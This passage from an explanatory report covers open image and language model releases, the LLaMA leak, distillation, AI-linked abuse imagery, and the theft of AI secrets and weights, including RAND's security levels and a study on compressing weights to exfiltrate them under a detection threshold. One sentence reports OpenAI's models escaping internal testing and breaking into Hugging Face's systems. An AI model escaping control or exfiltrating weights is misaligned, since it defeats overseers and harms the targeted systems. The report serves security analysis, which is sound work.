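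These counts depend on where analysts looked and what the public reported. Analysts may also miss more AI images as quality improves. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a polished look was no longer a reliable sign of an AI image in 2025. The totals also don't identify which model made each image, so the number that depended on Stable Diffusion is unknown. Fine-tuning is clearly part of the problem, though. The IWF reports that offenders can adapt a model to a specific child with about 20 pictures and 15 minutes of computing, and that some train models on photographs of past abuse, which victimises the survivors again.

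The training data also contained child sexual abuse material. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published the results of a search of LAION-5B. He used LAION's own scores to pick out links to probably explicit images, then compared the images with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Removing those entries does not remove the capability, because a model can combine what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked further safeguards.

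Other services sell sexual fakes to people who do not want to run a model themselves. "Nudification" apps take a photograph of a clothed person and return a fake nude. The research company Graphika studied 34 providers in 2023 and estimated from web traffic that their sites had 24 million unique visitors that September. It attributed the industry's growth mainly to open image models becoming better and more accessible. The traffic figures do not show how many visitors made a fake, but they suggest that the audience reached far beyond specialist forums.

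In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

Governments have begun to act against the tools as well as the pictures. In February 2025 the UK government introduced an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool for generating child abuse images. The EU has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026, through an amendment to its AI Act that also covers AI-made child abuse material. Such a ban can drive services out of app stores and deprive them of advertising and payment providers, but it will have much less effect on someone who already has a model's weights.

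### Research, art and competition

Openness also brought at least some of the benefits Mostaque had promised. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) described the many tools programmers had built in the first six days, though he had doubts about training on artists' work without their consent. Artists could adapt the model to their own style and run it without paying for each picture. OpenAI had to compete with a free product, which gave it a reason to widen access and keep prices down.

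Outsiders could also examine the model and its data. *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* made part of Stable Diffusion's training set searchable, so that artists could check whether their work was in it. OpenAI did not publish its training images, so outsiders could not do the same for DALL-E 2. Thiel's search also depended on this openness. Closed datasets may contain similar material, but outsiders have not been able to look for it.

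These are good reasons to publish datasets and research, but not all of them require publishing a model that makes realistic sexual images. Version 2.0 was also open, and researchers could study it just as easily. Casper and colleagues go further and doubt that general-purpose image generators have any fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment. Artists and designers who use them at work would disagree, but Casper and colleagues are right that the people who benefit are mostly not the people shown in the fakes.

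### How many months the race saved

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Casper and colleagues accept that generators of offensive pictures were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". They blame both OpenAI, for proving that the technology worked, and Stability AI, for copying it.

The five months measure how closely Stability AI followed, not how much competition sped up the model's release. Its main components, latent diffusion (December 2021) and the LAION-5B dataset (March 2022), predated DALL-E 2. Someone still had to spend about $600,000 to train the model and decide to publish it.

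Two later events suggest that Stability AI's decision brought a capable open image generator forward by roughly three to eight months. In December 2022 the South Korean company Kakao Brain published the weights of Karlo, a model based on DALL-E 2's design. By April 2023 the American company MosaicML had trained a version of Stable Diffusion for under $50,000, about what the computing for the students' copy of GPT-2 had cost. The true figure could be higher, because both companies worked in a field that Stable Diffusion had made popular, and Kakao Brain was also following OpenAI. It could be lower if the Heidelberg and Munich researchers would have found another sponsor.

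A few months mattered a great deal to the people these tools harmed in that period, but governments and platforms needed much longer to prepare. The EU's ban took effect 56 months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Even by the highest of these estimates, legislators would have had only eight more months before the weights were public.

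## 2023: the LLaMA leak and the first cheap imitations of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3. Three months later Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion version scored higher than GPT-3 on most tests, though GPT-3 had over ten times as many parameters. Meta had trained small models on far more text than was usual, all of it from public sources. Small models are cheap to run, so people without a data centre can make use of a copy.

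Training the largest version of LLaMA took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. That would have cost about $4 million at $4 per chip-hour, the rate that Mostaque's figures for Stable Diffusion imply.

Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that forbade commercial use. It wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it set these limits "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

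Rivalry with OpenAI may have made LLaMA more urgent, but it does not explain why Meta shared weights with researchers in the first place. Meta had offered OPT-175B to researchers on request in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Some observers saw LLaMA as a response to ChatGPT. According to GZERO Media, Meta reportedly felt left behind, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, proposed competing through openness. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, called the trend towards wider release "a kind of 'race to the bottom'" and wrote that Meta was using open access to distinguish itself.

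### The leak

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, a link to download LLaMA appeared on 4chan and spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, a file that lets people download data from one another's computers, so no single website held the weights. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

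Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a large technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models. It also sent takedown requests, including one dated 20 March (Meta, 2023) that GitHub applied to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders.

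In November 2022, Cottier knew of no downloadable model that was clearly better than GPT-3. The leak let anyone download one, 33 months after OpenAI described GPT-3.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. The leak gave a head start to people who ignored the licence. A spammer could use LLaMA at once, but the licence barred companies from selling a spam filter built on it.

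### From data centres to laptops

On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It used quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes. Llama.cpp used 4 bits per weight, which shrank the file to about 4 gigabytes but made the model somewhat less accurate.

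In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on his laptop. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware. GPT-3 would have needed several A100 chips at over $8,000 each. Within three days of Gerganov's release, other programmers had the smallest LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, and on a phone. Both were too slow for practical use, taking about 10 seconds per token on the Raspberry Pi and 26 on the phone.

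Willison worried about spam, romance scams and automated radicalisation, since no company could supervise a model on someone's laptop.

### How distillation works

The leaked LLaMA had learned only to continue text, so a user who typed in a question might get a list of further questions. Turning it into a chatbot required fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Collecting these from OpenAI's models was much cheaper than paying people to write them, and training on another model's answers is a form of distillation.

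Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the term "distillation" for compressing a large model, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student. They observed that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers are informative. Given a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot". A student trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, as well as which answer is right.

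A language model assigns each possible next word a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so that the differences among unlikely answers have more influence on the student. If p_i is the teacher's probability for word i and q_i the student's, training reduces the loss

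L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. When the correct answers were known, Hinton and colleagues added a second term, −log q for the correct answer at T = 1, usually with a much smaller weight. They also multiplied the main term by T², because a higher temperature would otherwise weaken its effect on training.

Suppose a sentence begins "She poured milk into her" and only three words can follow. At T = 1, each training step raises or lowers a word's score in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the student's. The last two columns show that gap when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities and when it learns only from the word the teacher wrote, "coffee".

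| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from probabilities | Push from the word "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| tea | 0.39 | 0.20 | +0.19 | −0.20 |
| shoe | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

With natural logarithms, the loss is −(0.60 log 0.50 + 0.39 log 0.20 + 0.01 log 0.30), or about 1.06. It would fall to 0.72 if the student matched the teacher exactly. At T = 2, the teacher's probability for "shoe" would rise from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

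Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test images, although it had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

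An outsider who uses a closed model's API typically gets text without the full probabilities. The student then trains on pairs of questions and answers, and the loss adds up over the words y_1, y_2 and so on of each answer:

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | question, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Text carries less information than the teacher's probabilities. In the example, training on the single word "coffee" makes "tea" less likely, even though the teacher gives "tea" a substantial probability. If the teacher completes the sentence many times, it will write "tea" in about 39 per cent of cases, and the average effect will equal that of training on the probabilities. An imitator can therefore make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text.

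### Alpaca and Vicuna

Ten days after the leak, a Stanford team published *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which described how to build a chatbot from the smallest LLaMA. The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They prompted text-davinci-003, a relative of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold through its API, with samples of these to generate more in the same style. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

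Five of the students who built Alpaca then compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The team warned that the test was small and that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, Alpaca named the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania.

The students' $600 did not include the cost of making LLaMA. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the 7-billion-parameter version, about 3,400 times as many as the fine-tuning took.

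Taori and colleagues recognised that their method would also help people with bad intentions. They published it with the training data, arguing that researchers would benefit more and that the method was so simple that withholding the data would add little protection. They prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competitors. They soon took down their public demonstration, citing its cost and its weak content filters.

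LMSYS, a group of researchers at Berkeley and several other universities, followed with *Vicuna* (2023) on 30 March. The team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. Training took a day on eight chips and cost about $300. OpenAI could not have prevented this by banning the team from its API, because users had already made ChatGPT's answers public.

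To evaluate Vicuna, the team had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions. Vicuna's total score was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45 per cent of the questions. The team called this "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, and GPT-4 was not very good at grading mathematics and programming.

### The "no moat" memo

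In early April a senior Google engineer, Luke Sernau, circulated a memo inside the company, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat is an advantage that protects a business from competitors. Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI had focused on each other and overlooked programmers working with open models. He said these programmers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

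He attributed this to LLaMA and to a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains a small set of extra numbers that modify a model's weights, instead of changing all the weights themselves. One programmer had used it to reproduce Alpaca's training within hours on a single gaming graphics card. People could share the small add-on without sharing Meta's weights, and could combine it with other people's improvements. Sernau thought many quick improvements to small models would eventually outweigh a large model's head start.

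He considered Google's control over its models "a fiction", because anyone who wanted to use a model for something Google forbade could choose a free one instead. He advised Google to publish the weights of some of its small models. If competitors reason this way, one leak can lead to further releases. Once a similar model is public, each company provides less protection by being cautious but still loses just as many customers.

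Sernau cited Vicuna and Koala, a similar chatbot from Berkeley, as evidence that the free models were nearly as good, though he called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect". In more than half of comparisons, people preferred Koala's answer to ChatGPT's or had no preference. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo. So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, though he told The Verge that he believed it was genuine.

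### Copying style and copying ability

Koala's developers soon undermined that evidence themselves. In May, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reported more careful tests of a series of ChatGPT imitations. The researchers trained these from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models, varying the training text from 300,000 to 150 million tokens.

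Their broad collection covered all sorts of requests, with about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. A narrow collection contained 6,000 trivia questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge.

About 70 paid raters compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which model had written which answer. They judged about 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Training on more imitation data hardly changed the ratings, but starting from a larger model raised them. The results were similar when the researchers used GPT-4 to rate the answers.

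The results were very different when the researchers used tests with known answers. Training on the broad collection did not improve the models' factual knowledge, programming, or performance on multiple-choice exams. It made them worse on Natural Questions, a test on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Starting model | Before imitation | After broad data | After trivia data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
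| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 per cent of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation did so 81 per cent of the time. Nearly all the imitations' answers had an authoritative tone. When asked a technical question about machine learning, the best imitation gave a neatly organised explanation that was almost entirely wrong. Raters who lacked specialist knowledge or had little time could easily miss such errors.

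Gudibande and colleagues attributed the result to the small amount of training involved in imitation. A model acquires most of its knowledge when it first learns from trillions of words, and a little fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it already knows. Even their largest fine-tuning dataset was over 6,000 times smaller than the text Meta had used to train LLaMA. They concluded that developers of open models should build better starting models rather than imitate closed ones, and that a company with a large lead in ability could keep it.

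The trivia results make that less reassuring. After training on only 6,000 examples, the larger LLaMA closed almost two-thirds of its gap with ChatGPT on that one test. Someone who wants a single dangerous skill does not need to copy the teacher's other abilities. But trivia is very different from hacking or biology, and the experiment does not measure how well those skills would transfer.

The imitations also became less toxic with more training, because they learned to decline offensive requests as ChatGPT did. Distillation can therefore also copy a teacher model's refusals if developers leave them in the training data, though further fine-tuning can remove them.

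Sernau was right that LLaMA had made experiments cheap and that a developer could no longer decide alone who used such models, but he was wrong that the results nearly equaled ChatGPT. Much of what the imitators achieved in these months came from the leaked weights, and distillation mainly made those weights easier to use.

Gudibande and colleagues noted that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and training on it, and that better methods might change the result. They assumed that a student would learn from short, finished answers, and this assumption later failed. If a teacher answers a hard mathematics problem with just a number, the student trains on only a few tokens, none of which shows the method. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and spells out each step, so the student learns to produce the steps as well. Developers were not yet using such long traces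 in early 2023. When they later trained students on them, the students gained real ability in mathematics and programming. Those students also started from stronger base models, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that the base model matters.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely (US Senate, 2023). They asked what risks the company had assessed beforehand, how many researchers it had approved, and why it had not offered access through an API instead. They accepted that open models could help research and competition, but argued that developers could update and control centralised models more effectively.

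The senators had asked both LLaMA and ChatGPT to write a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote the note, which was to be expected because Meta had not trained it to refuse anything. The misuse of LLaMA they cited was mild, mainly people using it to write Tinder profiles and messages. They also listed worse abuses of ChatGPT, including malware and phishing, so the evidence by June did not show that the leak had caused more harm than closed chatbots had.

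Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Anyone who accepted the licence could now download the weights and use them commercially. Meta had trained a chat version to behave safely, hired outsiders to look for weaknesses and published a list of prohibited uses. It argued that openness was safer because thousands of developers could find and fix problems. But like Stability AI, it could not make people who had downloaded the model replace a flawed copy or follow its rules.

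Meta also had commercial reasons to publish its weights. VentureBeat reported that LeCun had said in May that "the platform that will win will be the open one". Sernau had called Meta the one clear winner from the leak, because outside programmers were improving its model for free and it could put their work into its own products. Meta earned its money from advertising rather than selling access to a model, so it gave up less by publishing weights than OpenAI would have.

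If Meta would have released Llama 2 in July anyway, the leak brought weights of this quality to the public at most four and a half months early. But the leak may have made the open release more likely. Meta said it had received over 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA and praised what people had built with it, and some of that enthusiasm came from the leak.

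## 2022 to 2026: stolen secrets, leaked weights and the security of AI developers

LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta had shared them with many researchers, so the leak is poor evidence of how well companies protect models they don't share. Several other cases involve material that a developer had tried harder to protect.

| Developer and date | Material | How sure the public can be |
|---|---|---|
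| NovelAI, October 2022 | Weights of an image generator, source code | The company confirmed the break-in |
| Google, from 2022 | Documents on chips and data centres | A jury convicted an engineer, who is appealing |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | A newspaper reported it from inside sources |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Weights of an older language model | The chief executive confirmed the leak |
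| xAI, 2025 | Confidential files, allegedly | The company alleged it in a lawsuit |

### Two models that got out

NovelAI sold access to a version of Stable Diffusion that it had adapted to draw anime-style pictures. In October 2022 intruders broke into the company's private code repositories, and its source code and model weights soon appeared on 4chan. Hobbyists ran the model at home and merged it with other models. Stable Diffusion had been public for six weeks by then, so the theft gave people a better drawing style but no new kind of capability.

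In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Its answers resembled those of the best model then sold by Mistral, a French company that publishes some of its models and keeps others closed. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, and that the copy carried a watermark. RAND wrote in 2024 that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing LLaMA and Miqu.

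Meta and Mistral had both given the weights of these models to outsiders, and in each case one of the outsiders passed them on, so nobody had to break into either company to get them.

### Documents and know-how

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The intruder copied details of AI designs from a forum where staff discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual and had taken no customer data.

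The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he began taking files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Some of the files were blueprints for chips that Google hoped would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large models. Prosecutors said its documents indicated that it planned to copy and improve Google's computing platform.

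Police arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, as Fortune (2024) reported. Prosecutors later expanded the charges, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

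Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months, fined him $25,000 and ordered him to pay over $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today (2026). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

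The surviving convictions establish that Ding stole the files, but not that the files helped anyone train a model. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defense lawyer has an interest in making that claim, but there is no public evidence that the files sped up the development of a Chinese model.

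The xAI case is the least certain, because the allegations come from xAI's own complaints, one of them against a direct rival. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before leaving. The next month it also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this.

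None of these cases involved distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese companies of using distillation on American models.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed weight theft up to December 2025, and Ding's case, the most prominent of 2026, involved documents rather than weights.

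The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no criminal has stolen such a model and posted it online, since the NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks all became known when someone uploaded the weights publicly. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that spies haven't stolen one. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND notes that skilled, persistent intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

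Victims also keep quiet about break-ins. The press first reported the one at OpenAI over a year after it happened, and only because insiders talked to a journalist. If a state had stolen a frontier model in 2025, the public might still not know.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the usual reference on what protection would take. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They sorted the 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories:

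- running unauthorised code
- stealing or abusing logins
- undermining the system that controls access
- getting around that system
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- tapping networks that are hard to reach
- physical break-ins
- compromising suppliers
- bribing, pressuring or planting staff

They also sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level should stop the matching class and all weaker ones.

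| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation | One measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals seeking easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Approval by several people for sensitive access |
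| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Hardware that shields weights even while they are in use |
| SL5 | The strongest states' top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Storage with no connection to outside networks |

RAND judged that stopping an insider takes about the same investment as stopping a crime syndicate. The insider has far less money but starts with access. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a company would have needed the equivalent of SL3 to expect to stop an insider like Ding.

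The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably beyond the first three classes but within reach of states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. Strong defenses against one category of attack also do not make up for weak defenses against another. Perfect software will not stop a bribed employee, and guarding one copy of the weights does not help if an attacker can steal a forgotten second copy.

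The classes assume that people carry out the attack, but capable AI may let a small group do the work of a larger one. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### What the higher levels cost

RAND describes what a company would have to give up to reach the levels, but does not estimate their prices. The lower two are mostly good ordinary practice. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, so an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. It also requires a security team with the authority to overrule other departments. SL5 requires eight layers, and engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a serious fault in a product.

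In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Some of the equipment did not exist, some measures would take years to put in place, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer that starts on SL5 only when its model is dangerous will therefore be years late.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, and others called this unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought such limits would barely affect normal use, while opponents thought they would severely harm it and stop no one.

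### How long it takes to copy a model out

Limits on outgoing data matter because frontier models are so large. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, asked how much protection that size really gives. They considered an attacker who has already broken into a server and must send the weights out slowly enough to escape notice. The time needed, in days, is

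T = M × c / B

where M is the size of the model, c the fraction that remains after compression and B the amount of data the attacker can send out each day. If the defender has a probability p of noticing on any one day, the theft succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T

Their example model has 1.8 trillion weights, roughly as many as people believe GPT-4 has. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 3.6 terabytes. The table uses the upper end of their estimates for B, a compression factor of 32 and a 0.1 per cent chance of detection per day.

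| Service that the server provides | Data out per day | Time, uncompressed | Success | Time, compressed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 89% | 4 days | over 99% |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 6 days | 99% | 4 hours | over 99% |

For a text service, compression cuts the time needed to steal a model's weights from over 16 years to about six months. The type of service matters even more. Images and audio take up far more data than text, so the defender has to allow much more outgoing traffic, and the attacker can hide more stolen data in it. AI companies compete partly by adding images, voice and video. Each new feature of this kind makes theft faster unless the company keeps the language model's weights on separate servers from the ones that send out the finished media.

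The success rates depend heavily on the assumed 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection. At 1 per cent per day, the compressed theft from a text service would succeed only 15 per cent of the time. Brown and colleagues also assume that the chance of detection stays the same however much data the attacker moves, which favours a fast thief.

### How far compression really goes

A thief can usefully compress a model much more than is normal, because a badly damaged copy can be repaired later with further training. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that works well straight away. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, measuring the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

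| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 |

The compressed model kept nearly all of the original model's score at about a fourteenth of its size. Repairing it after compression took a billion tokens of training text, around 0.01 per cent of what Alibaba had used to train the original model. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored no better than guessing, so the compressed weights had preserved the knowledge.

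The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits, but it also got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference. Brown and colleagues suggest that still larger models could be easier to compress, perhaps by a factor of 160 for a model with 70 billion weights. That figure is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested whether the compressed model could answer questions.

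A compression factor of 32 leaves half a bit per weight, slightly less than the lowest setting in the experiments, at which the small model lost eight points. The compressed times in the table are therefore for stealing a damaged copy. Companies also often run their models at 8 or 4 bits per weight already, so the uncompressed theft would be two to four times faster than the table shows, and compression would speed it up less. Still, a factor of 14 would cut the text-only theft from 6,000 days to 429.

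### Defences against copying

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of altering the weights themselves. Training a small model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They also tried periodically changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could partly undo this, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder than rebuilding one layer.

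They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the copy was made. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second, and it was still readable after brief fine-tuning. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark like the one Mensch described in Miqu can help a company find the source of a leak, but it does not delay the people who have the copy.

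Limits on outgoing data slow theft. A developer can cap the total at what its customers need and compress the answers it sends them. This lowers B, and halving B doubles the time a thief needs.

That time counts towards the defenders' head start only if they already have the model. Developers use new models internally before giving anyone else access. If a thief copies the weights during that period, T is earlier than A in the formula for the head start and W is negative, which means that the attackers start before the defenders even with a staged release.

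### Guarding ideas

A company can protect its weights and still lose the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods, such as a better model design or a way of selecting training data. According to figures cited in the report, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

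A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Stealing methods therefore mostly helps developers who are already near the frontier. Secrets also vary in value, since the details that developers published saved GPT-3's imitators little computing power.

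Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A frontier model fills terabytes, but an employee can explain an important idea in a few sentences. Code, slides and chat messages also contain parts of such ideas, as the intruder at OpenAI found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain this knowledge. Six are new to the framework, including drawing people out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human sources, and thought even amateurs could exploit careless former staff, exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

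The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that no one person has all of it. The framework again has five levels:

- At the first, the company keeps its test models private and watches important devices for intrusions.
- At the second, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At the third, the company makes these divisions formal, monitors staff for unusual behaviour and bans personal devices from AI research.
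- At the fourth, it restricts foreign travel and allows remote work only from approved places.
- At the fifth, researchers work only at secure sites, possibly with living quarters, and nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive groups.

AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and these divisions prevent that. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection against states was necessary and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the disruption. A company may reasonably choose different levels for different secrets, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its methods.

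### Does racing weaken security?

The known cases offer clearer evidence that competition motivates theft than that it weakens security. Ding wanted to build a company, and xAI accuses a rival of wanting its secrets. But Ding began taking files in 2022, before ChatGPT set off the rush to release chatbots, and the NovelAI break-in seems to have resulted from an ordinary lapse at a small company. Neither case is good evidence that a developer cut security to move faster.

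Competition puts weights in more places. A company that wants customers quickly will offer its model through several cloud providers, let early customers run it themselves and use data centres wherever it can find chips. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Meta's and Mistral's experience shows that sharing weights with outsiders is risky, though a large cloud provider may well guard a model better than its developer could.

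A race also creates more targets. Suppose each of five developers has a model with the same dangerous capability, and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing it to thieves in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

If one of the five makes its model impossible to steal, the figure falls only to 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that one careful company can do little alone, because a thief can choose the developer with the weakest security.

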